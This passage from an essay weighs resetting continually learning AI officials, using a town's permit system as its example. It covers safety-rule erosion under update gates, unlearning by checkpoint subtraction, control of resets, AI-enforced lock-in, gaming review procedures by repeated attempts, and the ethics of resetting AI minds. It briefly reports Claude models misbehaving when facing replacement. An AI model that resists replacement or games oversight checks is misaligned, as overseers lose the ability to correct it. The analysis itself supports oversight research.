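Small losses can also pass unnoticed if officials compare each version only with the one before. Suppose a model gets an update every five hours, as Composer can, and each update lowers its refusal rate by 0.05 percentage points. A rule that blocks any update that lowers the rate by a full point would allow them all, and after a month the rate would be down by about 7 points. If the rule instead compared each new version with the original vetted version, it would block an update after about four days, provided the test was precise enough to measure a one-point change.

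*Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) reports a related problem that better measurement doesn't solve. The paper studied agents whose weights stay fixed but whose written rules change. In one environment, four overlapping rules kept an agent from using other people's login details. A program repeatedly proposed deleting a rule, and an automatic gate accepted the change if the agent then completed more tasks in a batch of 40. Deleting one rule usually caused no visible harm because another still prevented the misuse, but each deletion left less protection for the future.

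With this simple gate, the agent ended five of six runs inadequately protected. With a stricter gate that required statistically significant improvement, this happened in none of the six runs. In one run with a gate that also checked for harm, the agent still looked safe at the end, misusing login details in 2.5 percent of trials. A weaker model given the same remaining rules did so in 57.5 percent.

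The stricter gate failed when deleting a safeguard made the agent more productive. In a second environment, So and colleagues made one safety rule reduce productivity enough that removing it gave a modest but real gain. All six runs that tested each change on 20 tasks kept their protection, but all six that used 40 tasks lost it. The larger test confirmed the gain more reliably, so the gate was more likely to approve the deletion. They found that they could preserve the overlapping protection by locking the safety rules, or by testing the agent with each rule removed in turn. Nobody can lock an individual rule inside a model's weights, and the nearest equivalent may be the penalty that Liu and colleagues used.

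Approval can also fail because conditions change. *When Better Gets Worse* (2026) points out that a new version may score better in tests but be worse in use, because people respond to it. If the permit system starts accepting shorter fire-safety statements, applicants will start writing shorter ones. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) adds that the standards for judging updates may drift too. An official who has worked with the permit system for a year may come to see its way of handling hotels as normal.

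### Replaying only the lessons that reviewers approve

If the town has kept its training examples, it could instead go back to the January weights and retrain them on the year's lessons, leaving out any that look dangerous. *Rewind-to-Delete* (2024) describes a version of this for removing data. The operator returns to a checkpoint from K steps before the end of training and continues from there without the unwanted data. This takes relatively little compute when K is much smaller than the total number of steps, so the compute needed here also depends on how far back the operator has to go.

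The hard part is choosing the lessons for retraining. A reviewer would reject an example in which the system moved a hotel up the queue as a favour. But in the study by Shao and colleagues, self-training data made models less safe even though it contained nothing explicitly harmful. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) also notes that ordinary, well-meant training data can weaken safety, and proposes choosing examples by their effect on the model's weights instead of by their content. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest using their search method as a rough first filter. The town would therefore need to check both the content of the examples and their effect on the model, and then test the retrained system as if it were new.

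Training examples collected before a rollback may not teach the restored system as well as they taught the system it replaced. Cursor tries to train each version of Composer on that version's own interactions, because training on another version's interactions makes learning harder. Most of the town's examples from November came from a system that already had ten months of practice, and the restored January system would make different mistakes.

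### Subtracting one influence with a saved checkpoint

If the town knows which lessons it wants to remove, it may not need a rollback. Rezaei and colleagues developed Model State Arithmetic, which uses an old checkpoint to estimate how specific training data changed a model and subtracts that effect from the current weights.

Let θ₀ be the weights of a checkpoint saved before the model saw the unwanted data. The operator trains that checkpoint briefly on the unwanted data alone, which gives new weights θ₁. The difference, θ₁ − θ₀, is an estimate of the data's influence. If θ is the current model, the corrected model is

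θ − α(θ₁ − θ₀)

where α sets how much to subtract. The operator can also add back a similar term for data the model should keep. The permit office would train a copy of the January system on the hotel favour alone, see how its weights changed, and subtract that change from the December system. The rest of the year's learning would mostly remain.

In the main test, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on facts about 200 invented authors and then tried to make it forget 20 of them. Another AI model judged its answers. "Forgotten" is the share of questions about the 20 authors for which the original answer was no longer the closest match. "Restored" is the share for which the closest match was the answer of a model that had never seen those authors. "Kept" is the share of questions about the other authors that the model still answered properly.

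| Model | Forgotten | Restored | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any removal | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.94 |
| Never trained on the 20 authors | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Model State Arithmetic, checkpoint just before the data | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| Model State Arithmetic, much older checkpoint | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| RMU, a rival method | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.94 |

Model State Arithmetic removed most of the unwanted knowledge but damaged some of the rest, and fewer than half of the resulting model's answers resembled those of a model that had never seen the data. RMU removed more of the unwanted knowledge and preserved more of the rest, but the resulting model often refused to answer questions about the 20 authors, and a refusal can reveal that knowledge has been removed. The researchers conclude that no method is best on every measure.

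The method did better at undoing false information. A Llama model trained on documents with errors about real people and other well-known subjects had 44.3 percent accuracy on questions about those subjects, compared with 64.8 percent for a model that had never seen the documents. Subtracting the documents' influence raised the trained model's accuracy to 64.0 percent.

The older checkpoint in the table was saved about 3.5 trillion training tokens before the model saw the unwanted data, and using it made the model lose a good deal of what it should have kept. A town using this method should therefore save checkpoints often and record which examples the system learned from between them. In another experiment, the method still worked after the model had trained on about 20 million tokens of unrelated text following the unwanted data, so the town wouldn't have to discover the problem immediately.

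The town would, however, have to know what to subtract. The deputy mayor's request is a good candidate because it concerns one application and the town can look up the date. Subtraction would work less well for a general leniency that the system picked up from thousands of ordinary ratings, because the unwanted data would make up most of what the system learned that year. If the town subtracted all of it, it would lose nearly as much as in the rollback it was trying to avoid.

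## Who decides on a reset, and in whose interest

The argument for resets assumes that those in charge are able and willing to order them. A town that depends on what its AI delegate has learned may put off resetting it. A town may also make the opposite mistake of letting one official order resets whenever they suit him.

Congress meant the FBI director's ten-year term both to shield directors from political pressure and to stop them from growing too powerful. Rules about resetting AI systems need to do both too. If nobody has to reset a city's AI permit system, it may become entrenched, but if the mayor can reset it at any moment, it is unlikely to hold the mayor's friends to the planning rules for long.

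### Resets by schedule, on evidence or at will

A fixed schedule, such as the first of every month, requires no accusation and leaves nobody any discretion. But everyone knows the dates, so a deputy mayor could make an improper request on the last day of the month and rely on the reset to erase the system's memory of it by morning. The schedule also leaves a fault that appears on the second of the month uncorrected for about four weeks.

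A town that resets only on evidence of a fault keeps more of what the system has learned, but someone has to decide what counts as a fault. If the system refuses the hotel, the mayor's office may call the refusal drift. If a fresh January copy also refuses, the system probably hasn't drifted on this point, and a reset would do little except erase its memory of the request. Under this policy, a fault that produces no visible evidence would never lead to a reset.

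Resets at will are the quickest in an emergency, but also the easiest to abuse. The mayor can wipe the system's memory after making an improper request, so that no auditor finds a note of it. The mayor can also reset the system after each refusal and try again with slightly different wording. If the system grants such a request 5 percent of the time, the chance of at least one approval is 40 percent after ten attempts and 64 percent after twenty. A system that kept its memory could report that a request was the fourth of its kind, and a human clerk would probably have started keeping copies by then.

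If the system learns continually, resetting it at will can even train it to favour the mayor. Suppose each month's learning randomly raises or lowers its approval rate for doubtful hotels by one percentage point. Without resets, these changes would tend to cancel out. If the mayor rolls back every month that made the system stricter and keeps every month that made it more lenient, the approval rate rises by about six points in a year without anyone changing the training data.

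A human planning officer can resist a mayor partly because dismissing the officer takes time, attracts notice and leaves someone who can describe what happened. If the mayor could reset an AI system in the same job at will, the reset might do none of these things, and the system would be independent only for as long as the mayor tolerated its decisions. This matters for permits, benefits, tax inspections and other work in which the law requires officials to treat friends and opponents alike. A system that drafts the mayor's speeches doesn't need this independence, because it ought to do as the mayor asks.

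### Who can carry out a reset

A body with the right to order a reset also needs the technical means to carry it out, and these may be split among several organisations. When a town buys access to a model over the internet, its staff can end sessions, wipe notes and withdraw permissions, but the developer controls the weights. If a separate cloud company runs the computers, it can stop the service or restore a disk without being asked by the town.

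The developer also decides how long the town's vetted state remains available. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the earliest date the company might retire each model, and for Claude Fable 5.2 that date is 9 November 2027. A town that approved that model on 1 January 2027 could count on being able to restore it for just over ten months. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* explains that Anthropic normally stops offering a model to the public once it is retired. The town would then be unable to restore its January system, even though it would still have the legal right to do so.

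The balance of control is different on a government's own closed network. In a court filing in April 2026, reported in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic said that once the Pentagon deploys its models, it has no visibility into them, no technical means of controlling them and no "kill switch". It also said that the Pentagon can test the models before deploying them. Anthropic had a motive to say this, because it was fighting the department's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Newsday described the filing as an attempt to debunk that label.

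A federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk in September, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the vote was 2–1. The majority held that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to see keeping Claude in its systems as a national-security risk. In August, a judge in San Francisco had found a separate designation of the company unlawful.

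If Anthropic's description is accurate, the Pentagon could reset a Claude model on those networks without the company knowing. This protects the government from a supplier that might withdraw or alter a model in a crisis. But the company also could not report an official who wiped a system's memory to hide an improper order. Any check on such resets would have to come from inside the government, or from a court or legislature with access to the network.

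### Loyal copies and lasting regimes

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) described how a government could use software that imitates a human brain closely enough to do a person's work. It could put one such emulation through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, save it in a state the government trusted, and copy it billions of times to staff the army, police and bureaucracy. A fresh copy of the same saved state would replace each working copy after a short period, so that none served long enough to change its mind about the government.

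Shulman saw that resetting officials could serve very different rulers. A government might have one official for every resident, able to watch people in great detail. It could use these officials to suppress weapons of mass destruction, to enforce a liberal democratic constitution, or to create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

Twelve years later Shulman helped develop the idea in *AGI and Lock-in*. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would allow an institution to pursue the same aims for millions and perhaps trillions of years. According to the paper, digital error correction could preserve a record of the aims almost perfectly, and the institution could store whole minds to judge how the aims apply to new situations. AI systems that share the aims could do all the institution's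 work, and resets and supervision would keep those systems from drifting from them. If the institution began with most of the world's economic and military power, it could also stop rivals from growing strong enough to overthrow it.

Finnveden and colleagues examine what has ended past regimes. One cause is that rulers die and their successors may want something else. The economist Bryan Caplan considers this the main source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing, so most must lose power in some other way, such as a coup that soldiers or security forces launch or decline to stop. A regime whose soldiers and police were loyal AI systems would no longer face that danger. If Sandberg is right, loyal staff would prolong a dictatorship more than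 extending the dictator's life would.

There is also a limit to how far resets can go, according to the paper, because "constantly resetting every system isn't compatible with acting competently in the world". For work that requires months of accumulated knowledge, the experienced systems would have less power than the relatively unchanged ones that supervise them. For example, an AI researcher might spend months on a problem while copies that had spent much less time on it approved each new insight or design. These supervisors would only have to stop anything catastrophic, not judge whether every step was the best one.

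In the permit office, a fresh January copy could review the approvals that the December system proposed. It would probably flag the problem if the December system had begun to waive fire exits for hotels. It might also flag a staircase that met the current building code, because it lacked the changes made in April. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that an incomplete summary can easily make a good decision sound terrible. They suggest that the less-informed system should need very high confidence before concluding that the other has gone wrong.

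Supervisors may also change as they learn what the experienced systems know. According to the paper, if even a few of them notice this, they can raise the alarm, and the institution can reset both the systems under test and the testers. An institution with a strong fear of drift could go further. It could train weak AI systems to recognise an argument that tends to change its officials' minds and then keep its officials from encountering that argument again, or it could even stop work in philosophy.

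Resets that keep AI delegates from becoming entrenched can also entrench the people who control them. A regime could classify a good argument against itself as a cause of drift and reset any AI official who found it persuasive. Human officials sometimes turn against the people they serve, as William Sullivan turned against J. Edgar Hoover at the FBI, but an AI official that is repeatedly reset doesn't become disillusioned over a long career.

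Finnveden and colleagues argue that such an institution is feasible, but they do not say that one is likely. They think some stability could be good, for instance if an institution preserved basic rights while remaining open to change through democratic votes or moral reflection. They also assume that developers have learned to make AI systems share an institution's aims and to verify that they do, which nobody can yet do reliably. But a politician who wants to stay in office for another ten years needs much less than a million-year institution does, and moderately obedient systems that keep no record of his requests might be enough.

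### What a new government inherits

People may set up an AI delegate with good intentions and later lose an election. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) models what their successors can do with the system they leave behind.

In this model, governments can't easily defend language models' uncertain answers in court, so they add fixed thresholds, standard reasons and records. These create a fairly stable boundary between actions that pass review and actions that are flagged. Honest officials use this boundary to stay within the law, but a later government with worse aims can study it from the inside and revise a proposal until it passes.

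In an older bureaucracy, a leader who wanted to turn a regulator against political opponents had to persuade many officials to interpret the rules selectively. Some would refuse, and others might talk to a journalist. Peterson argues that an AI review process removes much of this resistance, because it can handle many cases and write plausible reasons for each decision. Once insiders have learned what the process will accept, they depend less on anyone's cooperation.

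Let M be the number of versions of a proposal that the new government can submit to one procedure. Let ρ be the chance that a version passes and could do serious damage to democratic checks, and let ψ be the chance that it then stays in force long enough to do so. The chance that at least one version succeeds is

π = 1 − (1 − ρψ)^M

The same arithmetic applies to the mayor's repeated requests for a hotel, with ρ as the chance that a request is approved. If ρ is 5 percent and no approvals are overturned, π is 64 percent when the government has twenty attempts and 23 percent when it has five. If appeals also overturn half of the bad approvals in time, π with five attempts falls to 12 percent. Peterson recommends both safeguards. A third is to separate the people who evaluate proposals from those who carry them out, which lowers ρ by making it harder to turn reviewers' feedback into a working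 plan.

Even these limits may not be enough when a government uses AI review widely. If the chance of success in each procedure is π, the chance of success in at least one of N separate procedures is 1 − (1 − π)^N, or 72 percent when π is 12 percent and N is 10. Peterson notes that the real risk could grow faster, because a trick that works on one model sometimes works on others.

Standardisation can therefore help at first and do harm later. The first records and rules make open abuse much easier to detect. Once an agency has good records, further standardisation adds less to oversight but still makes the boundary easier to learn. Peterson shows that, under certain assumptions, standardisation beyond some point increases the total risk. This might not happen if clearer rules also left fewer doubtful cases to exploit, a possibility the paper considers in an appendix.

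The model is about review procedures, but it also implies that insiders could reuse what they had learned after each monthly reset, because the boundary would stay in the same place, just as the hotel owner could reuse a successful argument. Alternating between AI models from different developers would make the answers less predictable, though this would help less if the same tricks worked on more than one of them.

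Peterson also doubts that a later, well-meaning government would fully undo the damage, because agencies will have built their services around the automated procedures by then. The new government can reduce the risk by redesigning them, but each further step costs more and gains less, so it may stop before the system is as safe as one it would have designed from scratch. A reset would help little because the procedures were part of the approved design from the start. These results come from mathematics, not observations of real governments. Peterson suggests testing them by checking whether automation introduced in a crisis shrinks back only partly once the crisis is over.

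### Whether a reset can wrong an AI system

Some philosophers think that future AI systems, unlike ordinary machines, could have interests of their own. If they do, replacing a system in December with a copy saved in January might wrong the system being replaced. Whether any current model has such interests is unsettled.

Gibson (2023), in *Synthesizing Methuselah*, considers a related measure for controlling an AI that would never age and matters morally as much as a person. Its designers could build in a date on which it irreversibly shuts down. The best reason to do so is that an ageless AI that took power might keep it for ever, since its rule would not end in death as every human tyrant's does.

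Gibson nevertheless opposes the built-in lifespan. Altering an embryo so that the resulting person lives for 40 years instead of 80 would be wrong, and Gibson thinks it would be worse to impose a limit on a being that otherwise had none. Some philosophers argue that endless life would become dull, but an AI might be unable to get bored, or could explore virtual worlds without end. It might even delete its memory of something it had enjoyed so it could enjoy it again. Gibson concludes that a limited lifespan would be prudent, but that this doesn't justify the harm.

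This conclusion seems too quick, because Gibson asks mainly whether the limit would be in the AI's interest and doesn't weigh the AI's loss against the suffering of everyone an immortal tyrant might rule. A stronger reason to doubt the limit is that it might not work. As Gibson admits, an AI powerful enough to become an overlord might remove the limit, copy itself before the date arrived, or design a successor without one. The limit would also end the existence of good AIs along with bad ones.

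A reset is less drastic than a permanent shutdown, because a system with the same weights goes back to work. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a closer parallel, in which a company creates Emma, a conscious emulation of a human brain. The company regularly erases Emma's memory, even when she behaves well, so that she never has a chance to form subversive plans. It also rolls her back to states in which she works best, and finds that she is most productive at bureaucratic tasks when she believes she has just returned from a holiday.

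Bradley and Saad think that a person might survive some kinds of memory erasure, but that deleting an entire copy of Emma would ordinarily destroy a person and so be seriously wrong. They think the company can't plead self-defence, because it created the danger when it created her. Compensating her with pleasant experiences wouldn't cancel the wrong either, just as a generous pay rise doesn't entitle anyone to punch a colleague. Bradley and Saad assume that Emma is conscious, so their story supports caution about resetting minds like hers but leaves open whether any present system has such a mind.

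Finnveden and colleagues accept that frequently resetting human minds would raise severe ethical problems. They reply that what harms a very different mind might differ greatly from what harms a person, and that designers might be able to build systems for which resets are harmless. Shulman's earlier paper suggests that someone who cares about psychological similarity, and not about the survival of one particular copy, might see being replaced by last night's copy as no worse than forgetting a drunken evening. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought the person dies.

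The survey offers only limited reassurance about resets, because the copy in that case keeps all the original's memories. Losing one evening also matters less than losing a year. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, leave open whether a copy of a mind is a new person or another instance of the same one. They add that deleting a potentially long-lived mind early might deprive it of a great deal and give it a strong claim to more time or to compensation.

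Training an AI to accept resets wouldn't settle the matter. Bradley and Saad argue that consent has little value if the company produced it through deception and brainwashing. The reply by Finnveden and colleagues is more persuasive for a system that never had an interest in continuing than for one whose makers trained that interest away. Outsiders might find it hard to tell the two kinds of system apart.

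The best frequency of resets also depends on what harm they might do. Over ten years, monthly and annual resets both erase ten years of memory, so if the harm depends on the total amount forgotten, the frequency makes no difference. If every reset ends an individual, monthly resets end twelve times as many as annual ones. If it is worse to interrupt long projects and relationships than short ones, annual resets may do more harm each time. A town that wanted to limit the harm could prefer a system that starts afresh for every case and so never accumulates much to lose, but this would not help if the system handling each case counted as a separate individual.

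Anthropic has taken some precautions that partly address these worries. In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the company promises to keep the weights of publicly released models and of models it uses heavily itself. Before retiring a model, Anthropic will also interview it about its development and use and record any preferences it has about future models, though the company doesn't promise to act on them. In a trial, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement but asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and give more support to users attached to particular models, and Anthropic did both.

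Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The Decoder reports that, as an exception, paying users can still talk to it. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz said that the original commitments went beyond anything he had seen at other AI laboratories, but that much remained to be done.

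Anthropic gives a safety reason as well as a moral one for treating models more gently. In tests, some Claude models misbehaved when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. If gentler treatment made a model less averse to replacement, it might also make a reset easier to carry out.

These commitments wouldn't preserve what a town erases. They cover the weights of Anthropic's models, but most of the difference between the permit system in December and the one in January is in the town's own memory store. The town could save a copy of that store before each reset, but the copy would still contain the note about the deputy mayor.

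### Limits on the power to reset

A town can limit improper resets without giving up on resets altogether. The main options deal with different abuses:

| Safeguard | Extra resets to escape a refusal | Skipped resets to keep a compliant system | Effect on an urgent reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published schedule | Makes them conspicuous | Makes them conspicuous | Needs an exception |
| Automatic timer | No effect | Prevents them, unless someone disables the timer | None |
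| Approval by several people | Prevents one person from acting alone | No effect | Delays it |
| Log kept by an outside body | Leaves evidence | Leaves evidence | None |

A familiar example of split authority, mentioned by Finnveden and colleagues, is the rule that two operators must act together to launch nuclear weapons. But requiring everyone to agree can block a reset that the town needs. Suppose each key-holder independently has a 10 percent chance of approving an improper reset and a 10 percent chance of refusing a necessary one. If two people must both agree, the chance of an improper reset falls to 1 percent, but the chance of blocking a necessary one rises to 19 percent. If any two out of three can approve a reset, both chances are 2.8 percent.

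These figures hold only if the key-holders judge independently. Three people whom the mayor appoints and can dismiss would offer much less protection. The town might instead give one key to the council's largest opposition party, one to the regional auditor and one to the head of the planning department.

Shulman proposed a more elaborate split of authority for rival countries that want to enforce a treaty. Each country would contribute its own emulated minds to a joint team of inspectors. All members could examine what the team saw, and each could warn the world independently if another broke the rules. The countries would regularly reset the inspectors to earlier saved versions, so that a country could admit them without fearing that what they learned would help an enemy attack it. Each country would have a reason to want the resets, and none would control them alone.

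Published dates help most when they limit early resets as well as late ones. Anthropic's retirement dates are a partial example, since customers know that a model won't disappear before a certain day. A town could announce that it will reset the permit system on the first of each month and at no other time unless two key-holders approve an emergency reset. After an emergency reset, a human official could decide any application that the system had recently refused, so the mayor would gain nothing by resetting it in the hope of a different answer.

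The log should record who ordered the reset, their reasons, which copy the staff restored and which cases were open. Staff should keep it where neither the mayor nor the permit system can alter it. The auditor could also hold a sealed copy of the system's memory for a few years and open it only if somebody alleges abuse. This would preserve evidence of the deputy mayor's request, and might let the town return some of the memory if it later turned out that the AI system had an interest in keeping it. Opening the copy should require more than one key, so that the auditor doesn't gain leverage by holding it.

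None of these measures restricts what the approved copy contains. A mayor who can quietly replace it with one that favours hotels does not need to order extra resets. Changing the approved copy therefore needs at least as much scrutiny as an emergency reset. The council could require outside testing and a public vote before a change takes effect, and a new council should have to follow the same procedure before installing its own version.
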